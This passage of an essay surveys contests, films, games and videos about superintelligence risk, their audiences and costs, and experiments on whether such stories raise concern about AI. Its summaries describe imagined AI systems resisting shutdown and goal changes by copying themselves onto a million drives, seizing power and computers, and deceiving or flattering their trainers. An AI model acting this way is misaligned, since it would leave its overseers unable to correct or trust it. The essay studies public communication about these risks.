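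Mako Yass of Auckland, a self-described "stray philosopher-designer", won first prize. In his world, *To Light*, an AI has designed a pill that greatly extends life and gets rid of most diseases, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the winners.

The second-prize world, *Meraki*, has more to do with machine minds. Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres built it, and one of the centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes it in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The largest supercomputer ever built, underground in Antarctica, runs Core Central, an AI that directs a hierarchy of continental and regional Cores. Together they administer most of human society. People seldom notice the Cores, which are "too incomprehensibly alien and distant for human interaction", and deal with Avatars instead. Avatars are jovial, often have bodies, and work as teachers,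 doctors, therapists and diplomats. They "appear to have mental states", which leaves open whether they feel anything.

*Meraki* thus separates power from personality, which awakening stories combine. The powerful Cores have no personality that a human could recognize, and the Avatars that do have one take instructions. A United Nations agency, staffed by humans and Avatars, checks that Core Central takes account of the values of many cultures. CSER adds that systems this powerful could be extremely dangerous without such safeguards, but it gives more of the credit to a large increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. Nobody in this world relies on the Cores being kind or worries that they will wake up. To turn it into a catastrophe, a novelist would only need to give Core Central slightly wrong goals, and the friendly Avatars would help keep people calm as it unfolded.

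*Hall of Mirrors*, a third-prize winner, avoids the problem by keeping AGI away from practical affairs. Narrower AI systems remake the world instead. The Future of Life Institute describes a society where life is better for most people but which remains unequal and has split into media bubbles. In its podcast trailer introducing the winning worlds, the institute said it was "not endorsing any one idea".

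*FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced a similar contest for television writers, the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which the institute ran with the organization Hollywood, Health & Society and the Writers Guild of America East. Entrants had to write the first episode of a series set in a future most people would like. According to Scientific American, the winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until somebody commits a murder.

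### Asking for the danger

Two years later the institute asked a very different question: "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) accepted work in any format between 31 May and 31 August 2024. Nine judges scored more than 180 entries on three criteria:

1. Conveying the risks of superintelligence effectively to the intended audience. The institute called this the most important criterion and warned that entries weak on it were "very unlikely to succeed".
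2. Scientific accuracy and plausibility, which meant agreeing with what is known about AI or describing something that could really happen.
3. Accessibility and portability, so that many kinds of people could enjoy the work in many settings.

The institute had planned to give five prizes of $10,000. It liked one film so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000, which brought the total to $70,000. Seven runners-up received honourable mentions but no money.

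No rule excluded conscious machines, but a story about a computer that wakes up and hates its makers might have lost marks for accuracy. Most of the nine judges worked in communications, ethics or governance. One was the institute's communications director, and another was head of compliance for Google's hardware division.

Many of the successful entries were not stories. One prize went to an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, another to an explanatory video with Lego animation, and a third to a set of magazine covers from the future, with descriptions and references. The honourable mentions were mostly explanatory videos, though some had a plot. In Ramiro Castro's guide for beginners, a superintelligence named after the footballer Messi pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. One of the judges, Elise Racine, noted that it does so "even without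 malicious intent".

### *Writing Doom*

The grand prize winner, Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024), takes place almost entirely in one room. The writers of a serious television drama about the British intelligence services are starting work on the sixth season, and the executives want the villain to be an artificial superintelligence. Max, a doctoral student in machine learning, has just joined the team after fans petitioned for it, and Jerry, the head writer, is appalled.

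The team begins with dangers it knows how to write, such as chatbots that take people's jobs, autonomous weapons, and bad people with clever software. In each, a person is the villain and the AI is a tool. Max says that with a superintelligence, the villain would be the AI itself. Someone complains that such a villain would be too easy to defeat, but Max thinks it would be impossible, which is no better for a television series.

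Most of the film is objections and answers, which put much of the argument from the first section into ordinary conversation. One of the writers says a machine can't want anything. The consultant, Gail, replies that people also say genes "want" to survive, which is useful shorthand even though genes make no conscious decisions. Asked why the machine's goal would be bad, Max gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program no human can beat. Training a machine to win, he says, really means training it to make its probability of winning as high as possible. Stockfish is so narrow that it can do this only by playing better chess. A much more general system could also take over more computers and electricity, including the electricity that hospitals and food suppliers use, and millions of people would starve.

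This goal is more believable than the paperclip factory's, because viewers may doubt that anybody would build a paperclip maximizer but know that people build chess programs. Sofia Pires, one of the judges, singled out this example for praise. Max defends the machine's pursuit of chess by wrongly claiming that there are more board positions than atoms in the universe. The usual estimates are about 10⁴⁵ legal positions and 10⁸⁰ atoms, though the number of possible games does exceed the number of atoms. His argument still holds, because 10⁴⁵ positions would keep any computer busy.

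Other goals also end badly. A machine told to cure cancer takes over all the world's computers to test drugs. Another, told to increase happiness, defined as dopamine, keeps a trillion caged rats on heroin. One writer compares the machine to a golem. So far, these examples fit the tradition of literal-minded magic that Wiener described, and better instructions would still help.

Someone then asks whether such a clever machine would know what we meant. Gail answers that people know sex evolved for reproduction, and they still invented condoms. Her example makes the same point as the titanium cubes in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, but it needs no explanation. A colleague protests that he does want babies. The film plays this as a joke, but it is a fair reply. Evolution did produce people who want children, so training might also produce a machine that wants part of what its makers want.

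Max's answer about chatbots is weaker. Max says a chatbot must know roughly what people value to predict the next word, but what it "actually wants" is to predict the next word. This doesn't follow by the film's own reasoning. Evolution rewarded reproduction and produced creatures that want many other things, so rewarding a model for prediction need not make it want to predict.

The best-known argument in the film concerns a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. The candidates know the child is watching, so they will all behave well. An honest adult might refuse to serve ice cream for dinner every night, while a crook would promise as much as the child wants. Suppose that half the candidates are crooks, that every crook promises ice cream, and that only half of the honest candidates do. If the child turns away everyone who refuses, two-thirds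 of those left are crooks, up from half. Trainers who reward a model for answers they like run the same risk whenever the model can predict what they like better than they can tell whether it is honest. Rewording the instructions would not help the child, so here the film's argument matches Yudkowsky's version of the story.

The writers then play a game they use for finding plots, in which one side speaks for humanity and the other for the machine. Humanity asks permission to change the machine's goal, and the reply is "The ASI says no." Humanity tries force, but the machine has copied itself onto a million hard drives. Someone suggests turning off the power everywhere, but nobody can think how to persuade the whole world to do that at once against an enemy it can't see. Jerry demands to know how the machine would kill everyone. Max doesn't know, and falls back on the chess comparison that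 Yudkowsky and Soares also use.

The machine they are discussing belongs in a goal-pursuit story, because the answers to the three questions are no, no and yes. The characters regularly complain that someone is "anthropomorphizing again." When one of them insists that a machine can't be evil, Gail agrees and says that apathy would be enough. She borrows an image from Stephen Hawking, in which the builders of a hydroelectric dam flood an anthill even though they have nothing against ants.

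One speech could undo some of this work. Max suggests that human hearing evolved to tell us about our surroundings, and that the love of music was a side effect. Nobody would give up music on learning that hearing evolved for something else. Destroying humanity might be like music to the machine, or like cutting down a tree to make a guitar. The analogy explains well how an arbitrary goal can matter more than anything else, but it relies on a feeling to do so. The blogger Pluimers (2025), in *Writing Doom*, collected YouTube comments on the film. One viewer, struck by the guitar, feared that we might be "farmed for their pleasure". Another understood that there would be "no silly terminators", and compared humans to gorillas losing their habitat. Pluimers chose the comments he found interesting, so they show that both readings occur but not which is more common.

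No superintelligence appears in *Writing Doom*. The fears in it are those of the people at the table, as in "Watchbird", so Shepherd doesn't have to dramatize a mindless villain. Her characters do have to, and they can't find a way. Max says that Western stories have taught audiences to expect every fight to be winnable, but that in the real world people sometimes "just lose". Mimi, another writer, offers to add an off switch and have the heroes throw some magic object into a volcano, which is roughly how the *Mission: Impossible* films dispose of the Entity. The team rejects this. The producers tell them by phone to "drop the 'super'", and the team decides to set the season in the present and make it about stopping anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

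### The other stories

Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, which won one of the $10,000 prizes, begins after people have handed over the decisions. A president announces the Plan to an ecstatic audience, while the people who have to carry it out wonder why it needs so many new data centres and why nobody is allowed to ask. Von Wendt says the story is about our inability to understand what a superintelligence decides, and he never reveals what the Plan is for. The danger comes from obedience to something nobody understands, not from consciousness or resentment. The answers are again no, no and yes, but because the Plan's purpose is left unexplained, viewers who already have Skynet in mind can assume a similar motive.

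*ZARA MARS*, another prizewinner, differs from the others. This graphic novel for older school pupils and college students follows Captain Zara on a nine-month voyage home from Mars in 2052. She talks through a mental link with the ship's AI, Sarvajña (Sanskrit for "all-knowing"), which the book's creators call a "sentient ASI agent". Zara and the AI discuss values, rogue AI, malicious people, threats to human existence, and sentience.

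Sarvajña is sentient, but that does not make this an awakening story. The character seems to be there to explain the dangers, and nothing in the creators' description links those dangers to its having feelings. A class could use the accompanying discussion guide to separate the two ideas. Still, a sixteen-year-old who first meets superintelligence as a sentient character may well conclude that superintelligence is sentient, which is part of what Javorsky complained about. The accuracy criterion did not prevent this. Alexis Harrell, one of the judges, thought the predictions "relatively accurate" and acknowledged that readers expect some sensationalism from a comic book.

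*Beyond Control*, a short e-book in English and French by Michael Backlund and Alexandra Sfez, is about four scientists who accidentally create an AI that is quickly approaching superintelligence. They are torn between wonder and terror and have less and less time to decide what to do. The danger grows with the machine's ability, and the writers' plot summary mentions no grudge behind it. As in *Writing Doom*, the drama comes from people disagreeing. Another judge, Beatrice Erkers, said the scientists were like children playing with a computer, and she was pleased that the ending held some hope.

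The three questions hardly apply to *CTRL+CMD* (Santos, Locsin and colleagues, 2024), because the game's AI is not a character. The player runs a technology company, choosing which AI projects to pursue and watching their effects on society. A session takes a few minutes. Justin Liang, the judge from Google, enjoyed the game and found it easy to use, but was "confused about the causal relationship between risks and harms". He couldn't work out why his choices had the results they did, and almost every technological advance seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity.

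That is a serious fault in a game with this purpose. A player of *Universal Paperclips* can see why the machine needs more processors and why it gives out presents to get them. If a game simply takes points away whenever a company invents something, players learn that its designers think AI is bad for people, but little about how it would cause harm.

### Illustrating an essay

By 2025 the institute wanted something narrower, work based on an essay by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre. *Keep the Future Human* calls on people to "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence. The contest page, also titled Keep The Future Human, offered more than $100,000 for digital work that would spread the essay's ideas and "motivate action in the real world". Aguirre and his colleagues judged entries on engagement with the essay and the contest's aims, creative quality, and accessibility, which now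 included a plan for reaching an audience. Scientific accuracy was no longer a criterion. The suggested formats included a plank for a political party's platform.

The judges chose five grand prize winners, ten runners-up and nine special prize winners from more than 300 entries. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) describes the top five, three of which are games. In *The AI After Tomorrow*, a board game, two players work together to find four "Solutions" that contain an AGI before six "Consequences" occur. In *The Alignment Game*, the player is an American-style "AI Policy Czar" who faces seven decisions and six possible futures. In *The Choice Before Us*, the player runs an AI start-up whose breakthroughs greatly benefit people while its systems become steadily more autonomous, general and intelligent. The other two winners are an animated explainer and *The Button*,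 a short story by Vaibhav Jain about a safety researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that her side will win the race.

Unlike Lantz's game, these three don't put the player in the machine's place. They are about what people should decide, which suits an essay that recommends a policy. But they also explain the danger without consciousness. In *The Choice Before Us*, it comes from the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a system could have all three without feeling anything. In Jain's work, the character who is afraid helps build the system, like Sheckley's Gelsen.

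The AI Fables contest of 2023, which was much smaller and not run by the institute, returned to the oldest form of these stories. It drew between 33 and 40 entries in about two months and gave $3,000 in prizes. Richard Ngo won with *The King and the Golem*, about how hard it is to know whether a person, a tool or a belief deserves trust, and about the harm of trusting nothing. In Alexander Wales's *The Oracle and the Agent*, which came second, people defer to a decision-maker that is better than they are. Each decision is reasonable and does some good, but small errors and inconsistencies add up to a calamity. Most of the older tales depend on an obvious mistake, such as a foolish wish, but nobody in Wales's story makes one. Fables suit this subject well because readers don't expect a golem to have a psychology.

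### Education or campaigning?

The institute campaigns against superintelligence and pays people to make art about its dangers, so it was likely to get advocacy. Aguirre was open about this purpose. In an announcement of the 2024 contest carried by FAD Magazine, he said that "Big Tech's out-of-control race" was putting the public at risk, that people needed to understand what superintelligence could mean, and that art was a powerful tool for education. The brief stated that humanity should expect to lose control "by default" of agents more capable than people in every way. That conclusion rests on a long and disputed argument, and an entrant who rejected it could not have done well on the most important criterion.

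The institute could say in its defence that it also asked for accuracy and, unlike most campaigning organizations, referred entrants to its opponents' best work. An earlier copy of its *Superintelligence Imagined* contest page recommends three introductions to the subject, five works on the risks and three that dispute them: Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's "Don't Fear the Terminator", and David Krueger's list of rules of thumb that would lead a sensible person to dismiss the risk.

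Both defences are weaker than they look. The institute wanted accuracy because it thought unrealistic art was "unlikely to motivate an audience to take the issue seriously", so it was treating accuracy as a means of persuasion. It suggested the three counter-arguments in case the audience was sceptical and an entrant wanted to answer them. Only Zador and LeCun are really on the other side, since Grace and Krueger take the risk seriously.

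Even so, the reading list may have done some good, since these works include opposing views that propaganda would have left out. Zador and LeCun argue that AI did not evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it seek dominance. A character in *Writing Doom* makes this objection, and Max replies that a machine can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off. Max also admits that the arguments are "really fuzzy" and that some of the best objections concern how goals form. When Gail suggests a pause in the arms race, Anders, who studied international relations, points out that a ceasefire doesn't always calm a conflict. Liang praised *Beyond Control* for its balanced debate about benefits and harms.

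A film's argument is no worse because a campaign paid for the prize, and viewers can judge the one about the five-year-old's company for themselves. But the prizes do affect what we can conclude from the contests as a group. Many entrants imagined superintelligence as a danger without malice, but the institute supplied both the danger and the reading, so their entries are no evidence that artists thinking freely about the subject would reach the same view.

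The 2025 contest is harder to defend as education. It promoted a single essay, the essay's author was a judge, and action was a stated aim. In the month when it accepted entries, the Future of Life Institute's *Newsletter archive* led with the news that more than 65,000 people had signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence. The contest page made its purpose plain, so this was not dishonest. But the only Solutions a player can find in *The AI After Tomorrow* are the four that the essay recommends.

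## How many people do these works reach, and which people?

The goal-pursuit stories described so far reach far fewer people than a successful film about a self-aware machine. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* took roughly $570 million at cinemas worldwide in 2023, and *M3GAN* took about $180 million. If the average ticket cost $10, the first film sold about 57 million tickets and the second about 18 million, excluding home viewing.

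*Universal Paperclips* has had about two million players, according to *50 Years of Text Games*. It gives no source or date for the number, so the total may well be higher now. *Writing Doom* had 500,000 views on YouTube by September 2025, according to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Michaël Trazzi, 2025).

Even a well-promoted documentary on the subject has struggled to fill cinemas. Before *The AI Doc* opened in the United States in March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, urged its supporters to bring friends or buy out a theatre. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days. The filmmakers said this was more than an average documentary sells in its entire run, but MIRI acknowledged that the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass".

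Counts of tickets, players and views are hard to compare directly. A cinema ticket usually means two hours of attention, while a YouTube view may last less than a minute, and one person can account for several views. Lantz's six-hour game may compare better by time spent than by audience size. If its two million players played for an average of 45 minutes, they spent 1.5 million hours on it, slightly more than viewers had spent by the end of 2025 on the most popular video about *AI 2027*.

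### A bestseller without a sales figure

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh on the *New York Times* print and e-book non-fiction list and eighth on the hardcover list, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI's announcements give these ranks but not the number of copies sold.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book ranked 13th among hardcover non-fiction in a *Publishers Weekly* list carried by the radio station WTOP. In another week's list, dated 13 October, the 13th-placed book had sold 5,855 copies that week (Publishers Weekly, 2025). If the two weeks were similar, Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold roughly six thousand hardcovers in the United States in the week it ranked 13th, plus electronic and audio copies.

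People betting play money on Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* put a 78 per cent chance on the book selling between 20,000 and 99,999 copies worldwide in its first year. This forecast fits the estimate from the lists. The book's indirect audience is much larger. MIRI (2025) says that the authors' interviews and appearances have had millions of views, though interviews usually present their argument without the story of Sable.

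### The video of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is free to read on the web, but its largest measured audience is for a video adaptation, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, made the video for its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The presenter, Aric Floyd, recounts the scenario, partly using a board game.

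Chana Messinger's team expected AI in Context's first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) compared its actual views with those of the channel's second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". She published the figures on 24 December 2025, but her table mistakenly dates the view counts to December 2024.

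| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Time watched | 1.4 million hours | 419,000 hours |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |

The *AI 2027* video had been out three months longer, which accounts for some of the difference. Messinger and Floyd (2026) report in *New Video* that it had passed 10 million views by 10 March 2026.

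An hour of watching cost about 11 cents. The video lasts a little over half an hour, but 1.4 million hours across 8.9 million views is about nine and a half minutes per view. That average could mean that most people left after nine minutes, or that a quarter watched nearly everything and the rest left almost at once. The difference matters because the events unfold in order, so someone who leaves after nine minutes may know that AI companies are racing each other but not how Agent-4 came to have the wrong goals.

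Messinger gives more than a dozen reasons for the success. The video tells a story, so people want to know what happens next and can sit back and listen. She thinks the subject was probably a major factor too, since a BBC World Service video on *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and another YouTuber's video about it got 8.1 times the channel's average audience. The video also looked like a film, partly by luck. The team had aimed for something closer to a news explainer, but its editor came from film and Floyd had been an actor. Messinger also credits a strong opening, an emotional ending, and constant testing of titles and thumbnails, which she calls crucial.

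These are guesses made after a success, and they are hard to separate. The second video had the same presenter, a similar budget and was also built around a story, but it got less than a third of the views, so storytelling can't be the whole explanation. The popularity of other people's videos about *AI 2027* is better evidence that the subject attracted viewers, but it doesn't show whether they liked the scenario because it was a story or because people were already talking about it.

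Some viewers found the video alarmist or too speculative, and others disliked its emphasis on America's rivalry with China. Messinger also links to a critique by Matt Reardon, who mainly complained that the video doesn't make an argument. This is the most serious criticism for anyone who hopes that fiction will explain the danger, because a viewer can follow a whole takeover without learning why a trained system might attempt one. The team seems to have had a similar worry. Messinger and Floyd wrote that their first two videos had been "circling around the central message", and their third, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adapts the story of Sable and also explains the reasoning behind it.

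Messinger says the team doesn't have good data on who is watching or on whether the videos change what anyone does. She estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On that estimate, the 1.4 million hours were worth as much as 467,000 hours of reading, at a cost of 34 cents each, or as little as 4,700, at $34 each. The view count is therefore a poor guide to the videos' value, though she considers even $34 an hour reasonable by the standards of the organization's other work.

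### Minutes per dollar

Manifund, a website through which donors pay for projects, had funded several AI safety videos and wanted to know what the money was buying. Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed counting "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" for each dollar. The calculation is:

views × length in minutes × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost in dollars

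Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for people picked at random from the whole world and higher for people who have more influence or money, or who are at a turning point in their careers. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video conveys something important. The average video by Robert Miles, a long-established explainer of AI safety, is set at 1. Qm is how far the person doing the calculation agrees with the message, from −1 to 1, so a video that argues for the opposite of what that person believes counts as a loss.

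*Writing Doom*, for example, lasts 27 minutes. When Abramovitch has no better information, he assumes that people watch a third of a video, so 500,000 views come to 4.5 million minutes. Trazzi believes the film cost less than $20,000, not counting Shepherd's time. At $20,000, that is 225 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. If the audience is rated 4, as Abramovitch rated the channel Rational Animations, and the other two factors are 1, the score is 900. If the audience is rated 12, as he rated Miles's viewers, the score is 2,700.

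Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar would buy about 10 minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, or about 24 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement, counting American viewers as three times as valuable as average. The wage and advertising figures leave out the cost of making something to show.

The ratings for audience quality are based on little evidence. In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Abramovitch says he asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He met nearly all of them at a shared workspace and a regular social evening in the San Francisco area. They all mentioned Miles first, and a few said they worked on AI safety partly because of him, so Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly. This is a sensible way to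 find out who recruits researchers, but it gives much less evidence about who informs the public. Anyone interested in public understanding would have to choose different weights.

Trazzi and Abramovitch also disputed the basic data. Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, complained that Abramovitch had underestimated the time people spent watching Trazzi's short clips by a factor of ten. Using his own figures for time and cost, Trazzi calculated a score of 389, compared with Abramovitch's 18. Even with Abramovitch's higher cost estimate, Trazzi got 160 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. The two also disagreed about the cost of unpaid work, which is a problem for the *AI 2027* video too. Floyd had told Abramovitch that the video cost $126,000, not $160,000. Both accounts put direct spending at about $50,000, so the gap comes from how they valued the staff's time.

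### Watching, learning and acting

A more basic objection is that minutes watched are a poor measure of effect, even if the data are correct. Michael Dickens, whom Trazzi quotes, suspects that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch's formula gives one enthusiast who watches for 100 minutes the same weight as 100 newcomers who watch for one minute each. Abramovitch replied that longer works are much more likely to make people act, and asked when anybody had last done something because of a video of a minute or less.

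Trazzi answered that funders who want action should count actions. He compared two videos connected with ControlAI, a campaign group that offers an online tool for writing to politicians. In May 2025 a little-known channel, Siliconversations, released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and a much larger channel, Rational Animations, had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. Trazzi gives no exact number for the second video, but fewer than 2,000 emails would be less than one for every 700 views.

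Trazzi thinks the gap arose because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to write, while a video that explains AI risk in general and adds a link gives most viewers nothing definite to do. The comparison is not an experiment, since the channels had different audiences and Trazzi heard about the emails from people involved. But the gap is large enough to make it hard to treat views as a measure of action.

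The number of emails sent doesn't measure learning either, because a viewer who already worries about AI can send one in 17 seconds without understanding anything new, and someone who has just understood why a machine might resist being switched off may not send any. Trazzi calls his own measure a bit short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He suggests comparing videos with the same purpose, such as introducing the subject or persuading people to act, and giving extra credit for originality. *Writing Doom* would benefit from this, since he thinks watching it once changes a person's mind more than watching another video about *AI 2027*.

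### Who is in the audience?

Some of the audience was already interested. Trazzi says he took in *AI 2027* by listening to an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, reading the full text along with the audio version, watching one video about it and then the one by 80,000 Hours, and editing clips from further interviews. He would appear in five or more separate counts. From talking to people who watch AI safety channels, he has the impression that they tend to subscribe to all of them, so adding up views across videos would overstate the number of people. Some of the audience know enough to argue with the writers. AI Futures Project reprints an exchange in which a YouTuber told the scenario's writers that they had ignored two of his four main concerns about the gap between test scores and real work.

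The same people also helped the book. Clara Collier's unfavourable review, *More Was Possible*, says the book is addressed to the "sane and happy majority" who have not followed the arguments about AI safety. But MIRI (2026) thanked its community for an "incredible" effort to make the book a success, and said it might not have become a bestseller otherwise. Its place on the list therefore partly reflects how well its supporters organized. They may have given copies to people who knew nothing of the subject, but sales figures cannot show this.

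The *AI 2027* video offers better evidence of newcomers. 80,000 Hours announced it in a newsletter to 500,000 people, who had at least heard of the organization. If all of them had watched it, they would still account for less than 6 per cent of its 8.9 million views. Only 4 per cent of the traffic came from outside YouTube, so YouTube's recommendations and searches must have supplied most of the rest. Messinger adds that the share of people who clicked on the video when they saw it rose over time, which suggests that YouTube was showing it to people who were keener on it than the newsletter's readers. These viewers were new to the channel but may already have known the subject, because YouTube recommends videos to people who have watched similar ones. In this case, those could be films about AI, war, technology or the end of the world.

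Information about viewers' ages and countries is rare. Trazzi reports that 61 per cent of his TikTok audience is over 35 and a third is American, but his clips come mainly from interviews, so these figures are weak evidence of who watches fiction.

A few readers hold political office. Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, Kokotajlo. Congressman Brad Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing in January 2026 and cited it the next month when announcing his push for legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI says various members of Congress have told it that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking.

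MIRI was promoting the book and does not name those members, who had reason to be polite. Some politicians also met the people behind the ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, so it is hard to separate the book's effect from that of a conversation. A politician's praise would also be weak evidence about the effect of stories, because most of the book is argument. When Sanders held a public forum on the subject in April 2026, he said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in Congress.

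Whether such readers matter more than millions of ordinary viewers depends almost entirely on the weight they get. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the American president might have a quality factor as high as a billion. One minute of the president's attention would then count about twelve times as much as the 84 million unweighted minutes that viewers had spent on the *AI 2027* video.

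## Do stories change how worried people are about AI?

To find out whether a story makes people more worried about AI, researchers have to compare people who have read or seen it with similar people who have not, because audience figures cannot show this. They have tested film stills, headlines, short essays and very short stories this way. Headlines and stories about AI harm tend to raise concern a little, while pictures and catchphrases have almost no effect by themselves. It is less clear whether they also change what people want governments to do, and the best evidence on that comes from research on subjects other than AI.

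### Why a story might persuade

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". A transported reader pictures the events, feels for the people in them and stops noticing their surroundings. According to the theory, such a reader also argues less with what they read. For example, a reader who might object at every step of an essay about how an AI could deceive its makers may object less when reading about Agent-4 in "AI 2027". They want to know whether the committee will catch it, and stopping to object would interrupt the story.

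Researchers usually measure transportation by asking people how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. A scholar of narrative reports in The Conversation that how deeply readers lose themselves in a story strongly affects how much their attitudes change. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that stories can shift beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

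*Universal Paperclips* may not fit this theory. Its players become absorbed in a set of numbers, and a player who loses track of time while buying processors may not be thinking about AI.

### What a survey experiment can show

In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how much science fiction they watched and what they thought of two imaginary technologies, one for uploading minds to computers and one for making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction viewed both technologies more favorably. The films may have persuaded them, but people who already like such ideas may also choose such films, or something else, such as a technical education, may explain both. Researchers can account only for the explanations they thought to measure.

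A survey experiment randomly assigns people to different texts or images and compares their later answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, including their taste in films. If one group ends up more worried, either the text or image caused the difference or the groups happened to differ by chance. Researchers can calculate how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance alone.

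Researchers often report the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 58th percentile. With n people in each of two groups, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. That is 0.23 for 300 people per group and 0.84 for 22, so a very small study will usually miss a modest effect.

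Nearly everyone in an experiment, including the comparison group, has already heard of *The Terminator*, so researchers can measure only the effect of one more reminder, not the effect of having grown up with it.

### Pictures and catchphrases

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents complain that this frightens the public with science fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the complaint on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018). They varied whether the survey called the weapons killer robots. They also gave everyone a list of hit films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their opinion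 on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, but the order of the questions was randomized, so the reminder's effect on heavy viewers is better evidence. However, these viewers were a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance.

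Young and Carpenter concluded that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the participants who weren't reminded of killer-robot films had still lived with them for decades. It did show that a campaigner gains little by mentioning the Terminator to someone who doesn't already care about science fiction. When participants explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned films, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

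Images do no better at changing people's attitudes to AI. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues divided 1,936 American adults among sixteen combinations of text and image in March 2020. Participants read an optimistic sentence about AI, a warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. They saw Siri and an Amazon speaker, two friendly robots, menacing film AIs (the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films), or no image. They then rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 to 4.

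The pictures of film villains had no effect by themselves. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the optimistic sentence, 2.50 among those who read neither sentence and 2.41 among those who read the warning. Only the difference between the optimistic and warning groups was statistically significant. The pictures did have an effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron next to the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and the speaker next to the optimistic sentence.

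Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people were unsure what opinion the pictures were meant to support until they read a sentence stating it. This seems plausible because a picture of Ultron may remind one person of danger and another of a film they enjoyed. The effects were small, with the wording explaining about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Everyone in the experiment also began by reading a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", so even the people who saw no pictures had read an idea close to the awakening story.

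### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and a comparison group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

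The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points among the 3,000 Americans in the February experiment and by 0.25 among the 4,800 in June, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. When the June participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, only about 3 per cent of the range, and it was no longer convincing after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual test by chance even if all of them were false.

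Reading about catastrophe did not consistently lower concern about present harms, so there is little support for the fear that one worry must displace the other. In the May experiment, whose participants were half British and half American, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. But the larger June experiment did not reproduce this, and on some other questions concern about present harms rose slightly. People in the June experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

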